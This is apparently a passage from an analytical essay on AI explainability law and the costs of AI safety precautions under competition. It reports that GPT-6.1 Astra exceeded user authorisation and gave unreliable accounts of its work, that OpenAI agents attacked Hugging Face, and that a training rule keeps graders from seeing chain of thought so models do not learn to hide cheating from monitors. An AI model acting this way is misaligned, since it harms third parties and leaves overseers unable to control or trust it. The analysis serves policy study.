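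The date for Article 86 is less clear. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so the postponement may not cover it. But the rule that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so an organisation could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until that rule applies.

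None of the three articles requires an interpretable model. Article 13 leaves the provider to decide how to make the output understandable, so an opaque model with good documentation and post-hoc explanations might comply. Courts have yet to decide how faithful such explanations must be. Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it generally doesn't cover diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. That roughly matches the jurors' votes, which favoured explanations for jobs and criminal justice but not for stroke diagnosis.

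American credit law is older and in one respect stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually relied on, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

A lender that uses a readable scoring model can easily explain why it refused an applicant. Suppose an applicant scores 590 and needs 620, while the average successful applicant scores 650. If 35 points of the 60-point gap from that average are due to high card balances, 20 to a short credit history and 5 to recent applications, the lender can give the first two as the main reasons and know that they are true. A lender with an opaque model has to estimate the reasons. If its estimate of the main reason is wrong in 5% of cases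 and it refuses 100,000 people a year, 5,000 of them get a false explanation.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that they had to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions, even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify any. The bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B in place, so lenders must still give reasons.

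In another circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that use AI not to pick a reason from the bureau's sample form unless it accurately describes why they refused the applicant. The law firm Morgan Lewis lists active and withdrawn documents in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, where lenders can check whether this circular is still in force before relying on it.

American law lets a lender use any model, interpretable or not, if the lender can accurately state the reasons for the model's decisions. In practice, this gives interpretable models an advantage.

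### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

These laws mostly concern decisions about individuals. Developers of frontier models have much more freedom to decide how much capability to give up for safety. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, but that it was more likely to exceed what the user had authorised and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

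The two changes may be related. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle finishes more tasks, but some obstacles are meant to stop it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later versions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so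 OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a dangerous model were popular with customers.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model, a day after dropping GPT-6 Astra. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. The company says Sol nearly matches Astra at coding, using a computer and professional work.

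Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports some of OpenAI's test results. Sol equalled Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost. On a test of computer use, Sol came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost. Astra did best on a test of scientific tasks, but it cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol.

Astra succeeds on 2.1 more computer tasks in every 100 than Sol. If a task costs $1 with Sol and $7 with Astra, a customer who chooses Astra pays $600 more per 100 tasks, or about $286 for each additional success. Few office tasks are worth that much, but Astra may still be worth the extra money when a failure is expensive.

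These results compare Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, rather than with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so they don't measure how much capability OpenAI gave up by shelving it. OpenAI also says that Sol was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, at respecting explicit restrictions and avoiding unauthorised results. So a newer model can improve both in capability and in staying within its limits, even though GPT-6.1 Astra did not. All of these figures come from OpenAI.

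### What OpenAI's other precautions cost

Other precautions slow development or use more compute. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and began to monitor far more of its models' activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company's new requirements slow its releases.

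The delay formula used earlier puts these burdens in the same units. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 6% in two weeks, so a two-week pause is like giving up 6% of the compute for a training run. If monitoring made a whole training run 20% more expensive, the delay would be ln 1.2/ln 5 years, or about six weeks. Both delays are short compared with the 2.9 to 4.3 years estimated for weight-sparse transformers. The formula leaves out the engineers' time, which may well be the larger burden.

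The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published in September, including a rule that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. The rule is meant to keep models from learning to hide cheating from monitors. It needs hardly any extra compute, but OpenAI gives up a possible way to discourage cheating.

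Even a rule with few drawbacks takes care to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's admission that some graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during the training of recent models. The reviewer, a researcher outside OpenAI, mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the consequences. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the mistake if OpenAI had not reported it.

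### How competition discourages precautions

A company that skips a precaution saves its cost, s, and may win revenue, m, from a more careful rival. It also bears some expected damage, d, if something goes wrong. On money alone, it should skip the precaution if

s + m > d.

Suppose two companies share revenue of 100 equally and a precaution costs each of them 10. If only one skips it, that company releases its models sooner and takes 20 of the other's revenue. Each company that skips it also causes expected damage of 8 to both companies, for example by making the public less willing to use AI. The table shows what one company earns after these costs.

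| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes the precaution | 40 | 12 |
| Company skips it | 62 | 34 |

Suppose a company earns 22 more by skipping a precaution, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and each earns 34, although each would have earned 40 if both had taken it. These invented numbers leave out the damage to everyone else, so the result is worse for society than for the companies.

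Anthropic used similar reasoning when it changed its policy in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

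OpenAI's pause in August is some evidence that a company will sometimes act alone. Anthropic was insisting at the time that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack, which must have raised its estimate of d. The pause was also short, and OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Companies may be more willing to pay for precautions soon after an accident than once people have forgotten it.

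### What shared rules could change

A rule that applies to both companies could make the precaution worthwhile. In the example, any penalty above 22 is enough, and both companies should welcome it because each ends up with 40 instead of 34. American credit law works somewhat like this. Every lender has to explain its refusals, and rivals can complain if one doesn't, so a lender can't gain an advantage by using an opaque model and ignoring that duty.

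The penalty must also be likely. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty has to exceed 44, so it matters how much outsiders can see. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six in the company for four months. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. The arrangement should make violations harder to hide, although thezvi points out that it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

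Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Companies can agree on technical standards faster than a legislature can pass a law, and they know more about the technology. But a voluntary body has no obvious way to penalize a member that breaks the rules or a company that never joins.

The most serious objection to shared rules is that they may not cover every company. If a company, perhaps in another country, doesn't have to take a precaution, it can win customers from the companies that do. The public then gets less protection than the rule was meant to provide, and the least careful developer gains market share. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone also applies to a country or a group of companies.

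Rules can also protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends half. A standards body run by three of the largest developers would have little reason to worry about the burden on smaller companies. Legislators can exempt small companies, but then a small company with a dangerous model might escape the rules.

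Finally, a rule may require the wrong thing. In some of the apartment experiments, seeing a model's workings made people worse at correcting a large mistake. A legislator who assumed that transparency always helps might still require every reviewer to look at them. Requiring readable models for stroke diagnosis could also reduce accuracy, which most of the jurors considered most important there.

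On balance, the case for shared rules is strongest when most of the harm falls on people who are not customers, as in the Hugging Face attack. The victims had no say in whether the developer took precautions. Where a company's own users would bear the harm and can easily notice it, competition already gives the company a reason to be careful, since customers can stop paying for an agent that lies to them.

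For systems that make decisions about individuals, a regulator could limit the errors that remain after human review without prescribing the type of model. This remaining error rate is e(1 − c), where e is the model's error rate and c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch. A hospital with an opaque model could meet the limit by improving the model or training its reviewers. A hospital with a readable model would have to show that its doctors actually catch more mistakes.
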